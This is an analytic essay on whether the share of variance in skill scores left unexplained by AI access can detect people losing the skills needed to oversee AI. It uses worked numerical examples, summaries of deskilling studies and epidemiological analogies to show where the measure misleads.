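# What variance shares can and cannot reveal about AI-driven loss of human judgment

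## The proposed measure and the loss it is meant to detect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's output and step in when the system goes wrong. Laws and company policies on AI rely heavily on it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human can notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or halt the system. Under the provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output.

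All of this assumes that the person overseeing the AI can tell a good output from a bad one. Some researchers suspect that regular use of AI weakens this ability, in which case people would still oversee AI but do it less well. One possible way to watch for such a decline is to track one statistic, the fraction of the differences between people's skill scores that their access to AI does not account for. Judging that idea requires knowing which skills are at stake, what it would mean to lose them, and how the statistic works.

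### Why checking depends on practice

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags, interprets the image and decides on treatment. In their account, whether anyone catches the tool's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. If the tool misses a bleed, it highlights nothing, and the patient then depends on a reader who would have found the bleed on an unmarked scan.

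That reader has an *oversight-relevant skill*, an ability that a person needs to check AI output, such as spotting errors, judging evidence or knowing when to distrust an answer. This skill differs from general knowledge about AI. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, distinguishes understanding what AI systems are and how they behave from being able to evaluate a specific output against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and one's own reasoning. A dentist could understand AI systems well and still accept a wrong diagnosis from one.

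A programmer who reviews code written by an AI agent is in a similar position, with far more material to get through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. To catch a fault that the tests do not cover, the reviewer has to read and understand the code. Some employees of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, worry that the deeper skills they need for both writing and critiquing code are atrophying.

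The worry is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using it and seeing whether it works. Experienced operators may therefore lose their skills after years of watching the automatic controls, yet they will have to take over when something is wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated systems of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the greatest investment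 in training.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, saying that extended use degrades the very capacities that reliable oversight requires. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them and may lose the ability to sense when a needed clause is missing.

It is unclear how far this has happened. In three randomized trials discussed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people who had worked with an AI assistant solved fewer problems after losing access to it, and a much-cited study of colonoscopies suggests a similar effect. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. It contrasts this evidence with a large body of research on earlier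 technologies that gives reason to expect otherwise. The mechanism is plausible but the size of its effect is unknown, which is a good reason to look for a way to monitor it.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and handing it over

The word "deskilling" has two senses. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, apply it to jobs, which are deskilled when the work left for humans requires less skill than before. They count it as deskilling when a chatbot lets new customer-service agents perform like experienced ones, even if no agent has become worse at anything. The sense that matters for oversight is a person's loss of a skill they used to have. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, stress that this loss is gradual and usually partial.

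Crowston and Bolici also describe a case of this personal kind. A company's accountants had relied on a highly automated accounting package, and when the company replaced it with a less automated one, they could no longer carry out a particular accounting process. The original package was not AI, as Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* notes. The accountants had used it continuously for more than a decade, and nothing in their daily output had revealed the problem.

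A junior accountant who joined that company late would have failed at the same task because they had never learned it. Medical educators call this never-skilling. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) explains that it may spread because people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the tasks organizations are most likely to hand to AI agents first. The paper warns that people could end up able to delegate work but unable to judge the outcome accurately.

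Deskilling can be detected by comparing a person's current results with earlier ones, which someone who never learned the skill doesn't have. For this reason, *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as the most visible of the harms it discusses. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that on a single test without AI, severe deskilling may look the same as never having learned. The speed of relearning should distinguish them, since people tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Greengrass also expects early deskilling to appear as confusion between similar conditions, which a test made up of easy, clearly distinct cases could miss. Both predictions still need testing. A further complication is what Greengrass and others call mis-skilling, in which a person absorbs the AI's mistakes and reasons wrongly with full confidence.

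Some people hand over a task and keep the skill. Chalkidis and Søgaard observe that an adult who already knows arithmetic loses little or nothing by using a calculator. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the displaced skill matters only in limited contexts. Which skills a person can safely give up depends on the job. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) uses the phrase "governable dependence" for reliance on AI that others can observe, that suits the person's role, and that preserves the capacities the role still needs. A measure that flagged all heavy AI use would be useless, because much of that use is fine.

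Two radiologists who delegate to AI may produce the same reports on an ordinary working day even if only one has kept the skill. The difference appears only when the AI is unavailable or wrong. It therefore helps to distinguish *unaided skill*, what a person can do without AI, from *assisted performance*, what the person achieves with it. *Internalized deskilling* is a fall in unaided skill that past AI use has caused and that lasts after the AI is gone. A low score alone does not establish a fall, because the person may never have acquired the skill. The definition excludes such never-skilling, which may be just as bad for oversight but needs different evidence. It also excludes falls with other causes, such as worse training, and the temporary clumsiness of someone who has just lost a familiar tool and will adjust within a week.

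### From scores to a variance share

The proposed measure starts from the spread of scores in a group. Suppose eight programmers each search a piece of code for 20 planted faults and are scored on the number they find. Four can use an AI assistant during the test and four cannot. The invented scores are 8, 14, 14 and 16 with AI, and 8, 10, 10 and 16 without.

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, here 96 / 8 = 12. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Four programmers are 4 points away from the mean and four are 2 points away, so the squared distances add up to 4 × 16 + 4 × 4 = 80, and the variance is 80 / 8 = 10. Squaring keeps distances above and below the mean from cancelling out and gives large distances more weight.

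Some of this variance goes with AI access, meaning whether a person can use AI at the time in question. The four programmers with AI have a mean of 13 and the four without have a mean of 11. If everyone had scored exactly the mean of their own group, all eight would have been 1 point away from 12, and the variance would have been 1. The remaining 9 comes from differences among people with the same access. The two pieces always add up to the total:

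variance of scores = variance between the groups + variance within the groups

10 = 1 + 9

The same split holds for any factor fitted by least squares, because what is left over is uncorrelated with the fitted part. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shortening AI benchmarks, proves this for the difficulty of test items.

The *variance share* of a factor, written R², is the fraction of the variance that the factor statistically accounts for. For AI access in this example it is 1/10, or 0.1. The measure under examination is what remains, the *unexplained share*:

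U = 1 − R²

So U is 0.9, which means that nine-tenths of the variance in fault-finding is statistically unrelated to who had the assistant. But R² only describes a pattern in the scores, and would be the same whatever had produced it.

A high U is meant to suggest that skill does not depend on AI, because people differ in how well they find faults and having the assistant changes little. A falling U is meant to warn that access to AI now explains more of the difference in how well people do. Suppose that a few years later the programmers with AI score as before, while each of those without it finds four fewer faults.

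| | Scores with AI | Scores without AI | Variance | R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 8, 14, 14, 16 | 8, 10, 10, 16 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Later test | 8, 14, 14, 16 | 4, 6, 6, 12 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The group means are now 13 and 7. The variance between the groups has grown from 1 to 9, and U has dropped to 0.5, which in this case is a correct warning.

### The case for the measure

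There is demand for such a measure. In the Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University predicts that deskilling will be "visible only in hindsight". He and his colleague Janet Rafner want organizations to set up metrics that track human as well as technical capacity. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes existing options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight works. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that a reviewer exists but not to learn much about what the reviewer can do, and few organizations will pay for a full study every year.

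Measuring U would be cheap by comparison. It requires a skill score for each person and a record of whether that person had AI available. A survey that already tests adults' reasoning or professionals' judgment could supply both by adding one question, and repeating the survey would show a trend.

U also has no units. If the programmers' results were percentages of faults found, every score would be five times as large and every variance 25 times as large, but U would still be 0.9. In principle, one could therefore compare radiologists who read scans, programmers who review code and lawyers who check contracts on the same scale from 0 to 1, without a common test, and see in which profession U is falling fastest.

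Researchers already compare groups in this way. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) measured how much 15 analytic decisions explain the differences in results among human research teams and among AI agents in a social science study. The decisions explained 4% of the total variance in the humans' estimates and 16% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Such figures can be unreliable in small samples. In the same study, the decisions explained 20% of the variance between teams when all 71 human teams were included, but about 81% in a subsample of 20 teams, because the statistical model overfitted. A hospital with a dozen radiologists therefore could not rely on a U calculated from their scores alone.

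Finally, the measure resembles *heritability*, which in genetics is the fraction of a trait's variance, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Geneticists have spent decades working out how to estimate such fractions and what can be inferred from them. Anyone estimating the share of variance in skill that is associated with AI access can draw on that work, including geneticists' warnings.

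U is still a proposal, not an established indicator. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) offers a closely related estimate, based on a mathematical model in which people choose between working alone and working with AI, and their skill changes with the choice. If the population has roughly stabilized and skill behaves as the model assumes, a single round of data on AI use and unaided skill is enough to estimate how much skill sustained AI use destroys. That estimate is an amount of skill on the test's scale, whereas U is a fraction of the variance, so converting one to the other requires further assumptions.

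In the example with the programmers, U fell from 0.9 to 0.5 because four people each lost four points. It would have fallen by the same amount if nobody had lost any points and a better assistant had raised the other four scores by four points each. So anyone who sees U drop has to ask first whether skill has fallen at all. If it has, they still need to find out by how much, because a change of 0.4 in U is not a number of missed faults or missed bleeds. They also need to find out whether AI caused the fall or the people with and without access differed in some other way from the start, and whether the loss lasts once the AI is gone or a few weeks of practice would bring the skill back.

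## Which skill and which contact with AI enter the calculation

In the programmer example, half the group could use an assistant during the test, and the scores showed how well each person did with the tools available. A U calculated from such scores describes how much the assistant matters during the test. That helps an employer decide whether to buy the assistant, but it is a poor guide to whether two years of using it have made anyone worse at finding faults.

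### Four versions of the measure

The phrase "variance unexplained by AI access" does not specify which skill the scores measure or which contact with AI might account for them. If the test allows AI, people who have it show their assisted performance, and if the test forbids AI, everyone shows unaided skill. The contact with AI can be current access or *AI exposure*, meaning how much, how long and in what way the person has used AI up to now. Combining the two choices gives four different measures.

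| Test | Contact with AI | High U | Low U |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI allowed | Present access | People with and without the tool do about equally well | Results depend heavily on having the tool |
| AI allowed | Past exposure | Experience with AI hardly predicts results when AI is allowed | Experienced users do much better, or much worse, when AI is allowed |
| AI forbidden | Present access | People who have AI in their daily work are about as good on their own as people who do not | The two groups differ in unaided skill, in either direction |
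| AI forbidden | Past exposure | Past use hardly predicts unaided skill | Past use predicts unaided skill, in either direction |

"Heavily" and "hardly" are relative to all the other differences between the people who take the test.

When present access is combined with a test that forbids AI, "access" has to mean having AI in daily work. Nobody has access during the test, so access measured then would not vary, and R² would be 0 and U would be 1 however much skill people had lost. Even access in daily work can mislead. A radiologist whose hospital installed an AI tool last week counts as having access, while one who relied on such a tool for five years and then moved to a hospital without it counts as having none. Any skill the second radiologist has lost therefore lowers the average of the group without access.

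The calculation bears on internalized deskilling only if it measures people's skill without AI and predicts it from their past exposure to AI. Even then, a low U does not establish a loss, because R² does not show whether greater exposure goes with higher or lower skill, or whether exposure caused the difference.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a proposed protocol for studying people who use AI to check factual claims. The protocol measures the effect of having the tool now by comparing results with and without it while holding people's history fixed. It measures the effect of past practice by comparing people with different histories on a later test without the tool. Trattner calls the first effect "tool-removal cost" but warns that, despite the name, it does not measure skill loss. Both effects are differences in average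 performance rather than variance shares, but the same distinction applies to U.

### Better results with AI, worse results without it

Suppose eight programmers take the fault-finding test once with an assistant and once without. Over the next two years, four use the assistant constantly and four hardly ever do, while its developer keeps improving it. All eight then take the test both ways again. The scores are invented.

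| | With AI, start | With AI, two years later | Without AI, start | Without AI, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 12, 12, 16, 16 | 17, 17, 19, 19 | 10, 10, 14, 14 | 6, 6, 10, 10 |
| Light users | 12, 12, 16, 16 | 17, 17, 19, 19 | 10, 10, 14, 14 | 10, 10, 14, 14 |

With AI, the mean rises from 14 to 18 and the variance falls from 4 to 1. Heavy and light users have the same mean, so exposure accounts for none of the variance and U is 1. A manager who saw only these results would conclude that everyone had improved.

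The heavy users' mean without AI has dropped from 12 to 8. The variance two years later is 8, half of it between heavy and light users, so U is 0.5. But U would also be 0.5 if each heavy user's score had risen by four faults instead of falling by four, because the gap between the groups would be just as wide. The means are needed to tell whether AI use goes with loss or with learning.

The assistant's benefit to the heavy users does not measure their loss of skill either. Having the assistant was worth 2 faults to them at the start and is worth 10 now, but half of that increase comes from the better assistant and half from the skill they have lost.

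There is some evidence of such a divergence among students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse on mathematical word problems in supervised tests but appeared to do better in unsupervised ones, where they could use AI. Scores can also converge without any sign of harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues describe an experiment in Argentina that gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. More educated participants outperformed less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations without AI and by only 0.139 with it. (A standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) When participants then answered questions without AI, those who had used the assistant did no worse than the others. The August 2026 version of the paper describes this as short-run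 performance, "not durable skill formation". So unaided skill may have declined when assisted scores converge, but the convergence is not evidence that it has.

### The same consultants with and without ChatGPT

A trial at the Boston Consulting Group shows how much two versions of U can differ for the same people. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes the trial, which tested in the spring of 2024 whether ChatGPT would enable consultants to do data science, which was outside their usual skills. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups; 573 of the consultants began the experiment and 487 completed it. One group received ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, and a short training in using it. The other received training in ordinary resources such as Google and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer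 each other's questions.

Each consultant worked on two of three tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. One task was to clean and combine datasets in Python, another was to find errors in statistical analyses and interpret the results, and the third was to build a model for predicting football matches. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help but would get the answer wrong on its own. They scaled the scores to the average performance of professional data scientists who worked without AI.

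Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. The tables in an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, also give the share of variance that goes with having ChatGPT:

| Task | Gain in percentage points | R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 49 | 0.360 | 0.640 |
| Statistics | 20 | 0.151 | 0.849 |
| Prediction | 17 | 0.056 | 0.944 |

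The gains on statistics and prediction are nearly equal, yet R² is almost three times as large for statistics. The consultants' prediction scores varied more for other reasons, so a similar gain accounted for a smaller share of the variance. This is one reason a difference in U between two tasks doesn't necessarily mean that AI helps more with one than the other.

Afterwards, both groups answered technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Across five questions, the ChatGPT group scored between 7.5 percentage points lower and 4.9 points higher than the other group, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. Each difference corresponds to less than 1% of the variance in the answers to that question. So U is 0.64 for coding with ChatGPT available and above 0.99 for each question without it.

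The high U without ChatGPT is weak evidence that AI use is harmless. Most of these consultants had little or no coding experience, so they had little skill to lose, and they used ChatGPT for a few hours at most. The comparison group had spent that time practising. Some questions were too easy to reveal much; 91% of the comparison group answered one of them correctly.

After the experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked all participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. For the four problems it could not solve, the ChatGPT group put its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the comparison group did, although the groups had been similarly confident beforehand. Knowing when to distrust an answer is a skill relevant to oversight, and a test of data science knowledge would have missed this change. Researchers who choose "unaided skill" as the outcome therefore still have to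 decide which skill to test.

### Access, use and manner of use

Access to AI is an imperfect measure of its use. Cruces and colleagues found that 84% of the participants who had the assistant used it. They estimate that 13% of the others used some AI despite instructions not to.

This mismatch can change U considerably. Suppose using AI changes everyone's score by the same amount and access without use changes nothing. The gap between the two groups' means is then 0.84 − 0.13 = 0.71 times as large as it would be if everyone with access used AI and nobody else did. The variance between the groups depends on the square of that gap, and 0.71² is about 0.5. The mismatch would therefore remove about half of the variance associated with access, and U would be higher even though AI affected its users just as much.

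AI use also varies in kind. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (September 2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues examined how much of their own reasoning people keep when they can ask for help. The 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five logical rules. They worked without AI for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes when some could request help, and finally without AI again. The "AI" was a simulated assistant that was always right. Each request revealed the position of one object and deducted a fraction of the point that participants earned for solving a puzzle.

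The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to work without help, 43 to have cheap help and 39 to have more expensive help. People with cheap help made 6.67 requests on average, compared with 3.33 for people with more expensive help. Of the 82 people with access, 33 never made a request, but a measure based on access would count them as AI users.

All three groups improved, so this experiment measured learning rather than the loss of an established skill. The number of correctly placed objects per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and no help was suggestive but not significant at the 5% level.

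To separate what people could do at the start from what they gained, Wu and colleagues used a latent ability model. "Latent" means that nobody observes ability directly. The model infers it from accuracy and speed, both of which are noisy signals:

accuracy = average accuracy + ability + noise

log response time = average log response time − ability + noise

final ability = initial ability + change

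change = a + b × initial ability + c × solo share + noise

*Solo share* is the fraction of a person's time on a puzzle that they spend working before asking for help, averaged over the puzzles in the middle phase. Someone who works for 90 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later has a solo share of 0.75 on that puzzle. Two people can make the same number of requests and have very different solo shares if one tries first and the other asks at once.

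The estimate of c was 0.125 (95% credible interval 0.002 to 0.246), so people with a higher solo share tended to gain more ability. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, the estimate was 0.0004 (−0.122 to 0.124), so how often people asked for help did not predict how much ability they gained after adjusting for initial ability.

This finding is fragile. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero, and it includes zero once the model also accounts for the price of help. Solo share predicted final performance only slightly better than the number of requests did. Everyone who never asked has a solo share of 1 and a request count of 0, so the contrast between the two measures depends largely on the 49 people who did ask. The researchers also did not assign solo shares at random, and people who find a puzzle confusing may both ask sooner and learn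 less from it.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) offers a plausible reason for the pattern, though. It proposes that people who judge claims with AI learn mainly from the checks they make themselves, provided they receive a correct explanation afterwards. Someone who trusts the assistant can copy its verdict and be right without examining the evidence. Trattner also assumes that people check less as an assistant proves reliable. In simulations of people who had been told that the assistant sometimes erred but never saw an error, the share of claims they checked fell between the first and third sessions, for example from 44% to 25% under one set of assumptions. These figures illustrate the theory but do not test it. If the theory is right, a hundred hours with a new assistant is a different exposure from a hundred hours with one the person has come to trust.

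A monitoring program would therefore have to decide what to record as exposure, and its choice would affect U. Hours of use might explain less of the variance in unaided skill than solo share does. In the same data, using both measures never gives a lower R² than using one, so U could fall from one year to the next simply because the program had started recording exposure in more detail.

Low exposure also needs defining, because people who don't use AI may be practising the skill or neglecting it. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people judge 70% of claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no further practice. Practice with AI therefore makes no difference compared with practice without it, but adds 10 percentage points compared with no further practice. A program that put everyone with low exposure in one group would get an answer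 that depended on how many of them were still practising.

### Lasting loss, brief disruption and low effort

Even with a good record of exposure and a test without AI, researchers must decide when to give the test. Heavy users who do badly an hour after losing their assistant may have lost the skill, but they may also be briefly struggling with an unfamiliar way of working or unwilling to make the effort. All three widen the gap between heavy and light users and lower U.

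In the final phase of the puzzle experiment, people who had cheap help earlier were about as accurate as those who had worked without help, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. They may have learned less about solving the puzzles, or they may still have been adjusting to working alone. A single test a few minutes later can't distinguish between these explanations.

Effort is a particular concern when people lose AI unexpectedly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the researchers removed an assistant without warning and gave participants three more fraction problems, which they could skip without penalty. The researchers treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, not low ability. The distinction is imperfect, since people also skip problems they can't solve, but it shows that a low score alone could reflect either low effort or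 low ability. Paying for correct answers, as Wu and colleagues did, helps. Recording how long people work is less informative, because someone can spend a long time on a task without thinking hard.

A second test after a delay can show whether a deficit persists. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true, with and without an AI to talk to. Their unaided accuracy just after using the AI declined from week to week. Their accuracy at the start of each new session did not decline comparably, which suggests that they recovered in between. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI, so it cannot establish what caused the decline. Still, the same people can seem to be losing a skill or keeping it, depending on when researchers test them.

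A gap can also persist. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked with AI scored 0.41 on a quiz about the session's content, against 0.53 for those who had worked without it, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. This rules out a disruption that fades within two days, but the most likely explanation is that the AI group had learned less during the session.

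Trattner suggests a delay of perhaps 7 to 14 days before the main test, with later tests for people who use AI repeatedly in their work or education. A test after one week cannot show that an effect lasts for months. The delay also causes problems, because people who go back to using AI in the meantime add to their exposure, and people who work without it get practice. Taking the early test is also practice, so some participants should take only the late one.

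Relearning speed would add information that retests alone cannot provide. Three hypothetical programmers each found 14 faults two years ago and find 6 on the day they lose their assistant. One is back at 13 after a week of getting used to the change. Another still finds 6 after a month but reaches 13 after two practice sessions. The third needs almost as much training as a beginner. All three have the same score on the first day and contribute the same amount to U, but only the second and third have a lasting loss, and the second needs far less training to recover.

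This difference matters more when the skill is needed without warning. If a hospital plans to switch off its AI tool next month, its radiologists can practise beforehand, and a skill that returns quickly may be good enough. But a radiologist on duty when the tool misses a bleed has no time to relearn the skill.

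## Why the share changes as AI becomes universal

Suppose a monitoring program tests people while they aren't using AI, keeps good records of their past use, and waits long enough for any brief disruption to pass. Its U will still depend on how many people use AI. As use spreads from a few people to nearly everyone, U falls and then rises, even if AI does the same damage to each user throughout.

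### The share at each level of adoption

In the simplest case, a fraction p of people have used AI enough to affect their skill, and the rest have not. AI use changes a user's unaided skill by Δ, which is negative for a loss, and scores within each group have standard deviation σ. Suppose also that users and non-users would have been equally good on average if nobody had used AI, so the whole gap between them is an effect of AI.

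If the non-users' mean is m, the users' mean is m + Δ and the mean of the whole population is m + pΔ. The users' mean is therefore (1 − p)Δ away from the population mean, and the non-users' mean is pΔ away. Squaring these distances and weighting them by the size of each group gives the variance between the groups:

variance between groups = p × (1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p) × p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

The variance within the groups is σ², so

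R² = p(1 − p)Δ² / [p(1 − p)Δ² + σ²]

U = 1 − R² = σ² / [p(1 − p)Δ² + σ²]

Adoption enters the formula only through p(1 − p). This term is 0 when nobody uses AI, rises to 0.25 when half the population does, and returns to 0 when everybody does. The population mean changes by pΔ, which keeps growing as adoption rises.

For example, suppose each user loses half a standard deviation (Δ = −0.5σ). On a fault-finding test with an original mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, each user would then find 2 fewer faults.

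| Users | R² | U | Fall in population mean | Mean faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.05σ | 11.8 |
| 50% | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.25σ | 11 |
| 90% | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.45σ | 10.2 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.495σ | 10.02 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.5σ | 10 |

U is the same when 10% of people use AI as when 90% do, although the population has lost nine times as much skill at 90%. In this example, a falling U is a sign of skill loss only until half the population uses AI. If monitoring began when 60% of people used AI, U would rise as average skill fell, and it would be highest, wrongly indicating the least loss, when nearly everyone had lost skill.

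U stays close to 1 near universal adoption even when the loss is larger. If each user lost 2σ, or 8 faults, U at 99% adoption would be 0.962. That is higher than the 0.941 in the table for a population in which half the people have lost 2 faults each.

The gap between users and non-users stays at 0.5σ throughout, so measuring the gap instead of U could in principle still reveal the loss. But the gap becomes hard to estimate as non-users become rare. In a random sample of 1,000 people, half of them users, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.06σ. With 99% users, the sample contains only about ten non-users and the standard error is 0.32σ, so a real gap of 0.5σ could easily be mistaken for chance.

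### When everyone shares the cause

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. Rose argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that if everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, comparing sick and healthy people within it will not reveal that cause, only what makes some people more susceptible than others. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, for example, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why one person fell ill and another did not.

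Rose also compared the blood pressure of Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Individuals varied by about the same amount in both groups, but the whole distribution was higher in London. Someone could fully understand why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

Differences in susceptibility create a further difficulty for U. Suppose everyone in a profession uses AI equally, but half of them lose 1σ of unaided skill and the other half lose nothing, and the loss is unrelated to their earlier skill. The average loss is again 0.5σ. The variance rises from σ² to 1.25σ², so a fifth of it now exists only because people react differently to AI. But exposure is the same for everyone, so it explains none of the variance. U is therefore 1, and the unexplained variance includes the fifth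 that AI caused.

In *Epidemiology in a Changing World*, Pearce (2010) uses a hypothetical population of 10,000 people in two periods to show what happens as a cause spreads. Only the number of smokers changes between the periods. In both, smokers have a 20% risk of lung cancer and non-smokers have a 2% risk, so smoking always multiplies the risk by 10.

| | 50% smoke | 90% smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer among smokers | 1,000 of 5,000 | 1,800 of 9,000 |
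| Lung cancer among non-smokers | 100 of 5,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Variance explained by smoking | 8.4% | 2.0% |
| Cases attributable to smoking | 82% | 89% |

To get the last figure, note that 9,000 people with the non-smokers' risk would have had 180 cases instead of 1,800. The 1,620 extra cases are 89% of the total of 1,820. So smoking accounts for more of the disease and less of the variance. (A direct calculation gives 8.3% for the first period. The 8.4% is what one gets by squaring the correlation after rounding it to 0.29.)

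The explained share falls here for two reasons. The variance between smokers and non-smokers drops from 0.0081 to 0.0029 because p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The total variance also rises, from 0.098 to 0.149, because a yes/no outcome such as having cancer varies more as its frequency approaches 50%. Only the first reason applies to the formula for skill scores, which holds the spread within each group fixed.

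Pearce disagrees with Rose's claim that the causes of a population's disease rate are not necessarily the causes of individual cases. Pearce argues that where everyone smokes, smoking still causes individual people's cancers, and that we should distinguish what causes a disease from what causes some people to get it and others not. By the same reasoning, AI use could cause each reviewer in a company to miss faults they would once have caught, even if it is useless for predicting which reviewer misses the most.

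A widespread cause can also make other factors look more important. In a simplified example from Pearce, people become obese by both eating a lot and exercising little. When nearly everyone stops exercising, obesity spreads. Differences in exercise then explain less of who is obese and differences in food intake explain more, although the decline in exercise caused the epidemic. Similarly, analysts monitoring programmers might find that education and experience account for a growing share of the differences in unaided skill, and recommend changes to hiring, when the main change was that everyone had stopped reading code.

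### Where several groups stand

In some groups, well over half of people already use AI. Stephenson and Armstrong's *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, nearly all of whom use AI in some form. Two large surveys cover programmers. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives the fraction of those respondents who use at least one AI tool at work. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from the programming tools company JetBrains, covers more than 15,000 professional developers and measures how many use coding agents at work at least weekly.

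American schoolchildren are nearer the middle. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports results from a youth panel run by the research organization RAND, and K-12 Dive gives the figures for each school level. Doctors are at an earlier stage, at least in diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* asked US physicians which of 17 uses of AI they had adopted in their practice.

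The table places these groups on the curve. The loss of 0.5σ per user is still an invented number. The surveys measured how many people use AI and did not test anyone's skill.

| Group and use | Source | Users | U if Δ = −0.5σ | Fall in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US physicians, help with diagnosis | AMA | 17% | 0.966 | 0.085σ |
| US middle school students, homework | K-12 Dive | 46% | 0.942 | 0.23σ |
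| US high school students, homework | K-12 Dive | 63% | 0.945 | 0.315σ |
| Developers, any AI tool at work | Ardan Labs | 83% | 0.966 | 0.415σ |
| Developers, coding agents at least weekly | JetBrains | 90% | 0.978 | 0.45σ |
| UK undergraduates, any AI | Stephenson and Armstrong | 95% | 0.988 | 0.475σ |

Among the physicians, 17% use AI, compared with 83% of the developers in Stack Overflow's survey. Because these shares add up to 100%, the same loss per user would give both groups the same U, but the developers' average would have fallen almost five times as far. A comparison by U would therefore rank the two professions as equally safe, although comparing professions seemed to be one of the measure's attractions.

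The trend can also mislead, as the school figures show. Between May and December 2025, use of AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% in middle schools and from 49% to 63% in high schools. If every user lost the same fixed amount of skill, U would have fallen from 0.950 to 0.942 in middle schools and risen from 0.941 to 0.945 in high schools, even though average skill would have fallen in both.

A group's position also depends on what counts as use. The AMA found that 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, most commonly to summarize research and standards of care. A doctor who uses AI only for summaries may be practising diagnosis as much as ever. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students at the American college had never used generative AI during the school year, 59% had used it sometimes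 or rarely, and 13% had used it often or very often. If any use causes the loss, p is 72% and U is 0.952. If only frequent use does, p is 13% and U is 0.973. We cannot tell which side of the curve's lowest point these students are on without knowing how much use it takes to lose a skill.

It can be hard to keep a definition consistent from year to year. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that in 2026 Stack Overflow changed its question from whether respondents used AI tools in the "development process" to whether they used AI tools or agents at work, and stopped asking whether they were developers by profession. Respondents also choose to take part, and regular visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. A program that relies on such data could record a change in p, and therefore in U, when nobody's habits had changed.

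### Whether the amount of use restores the variation

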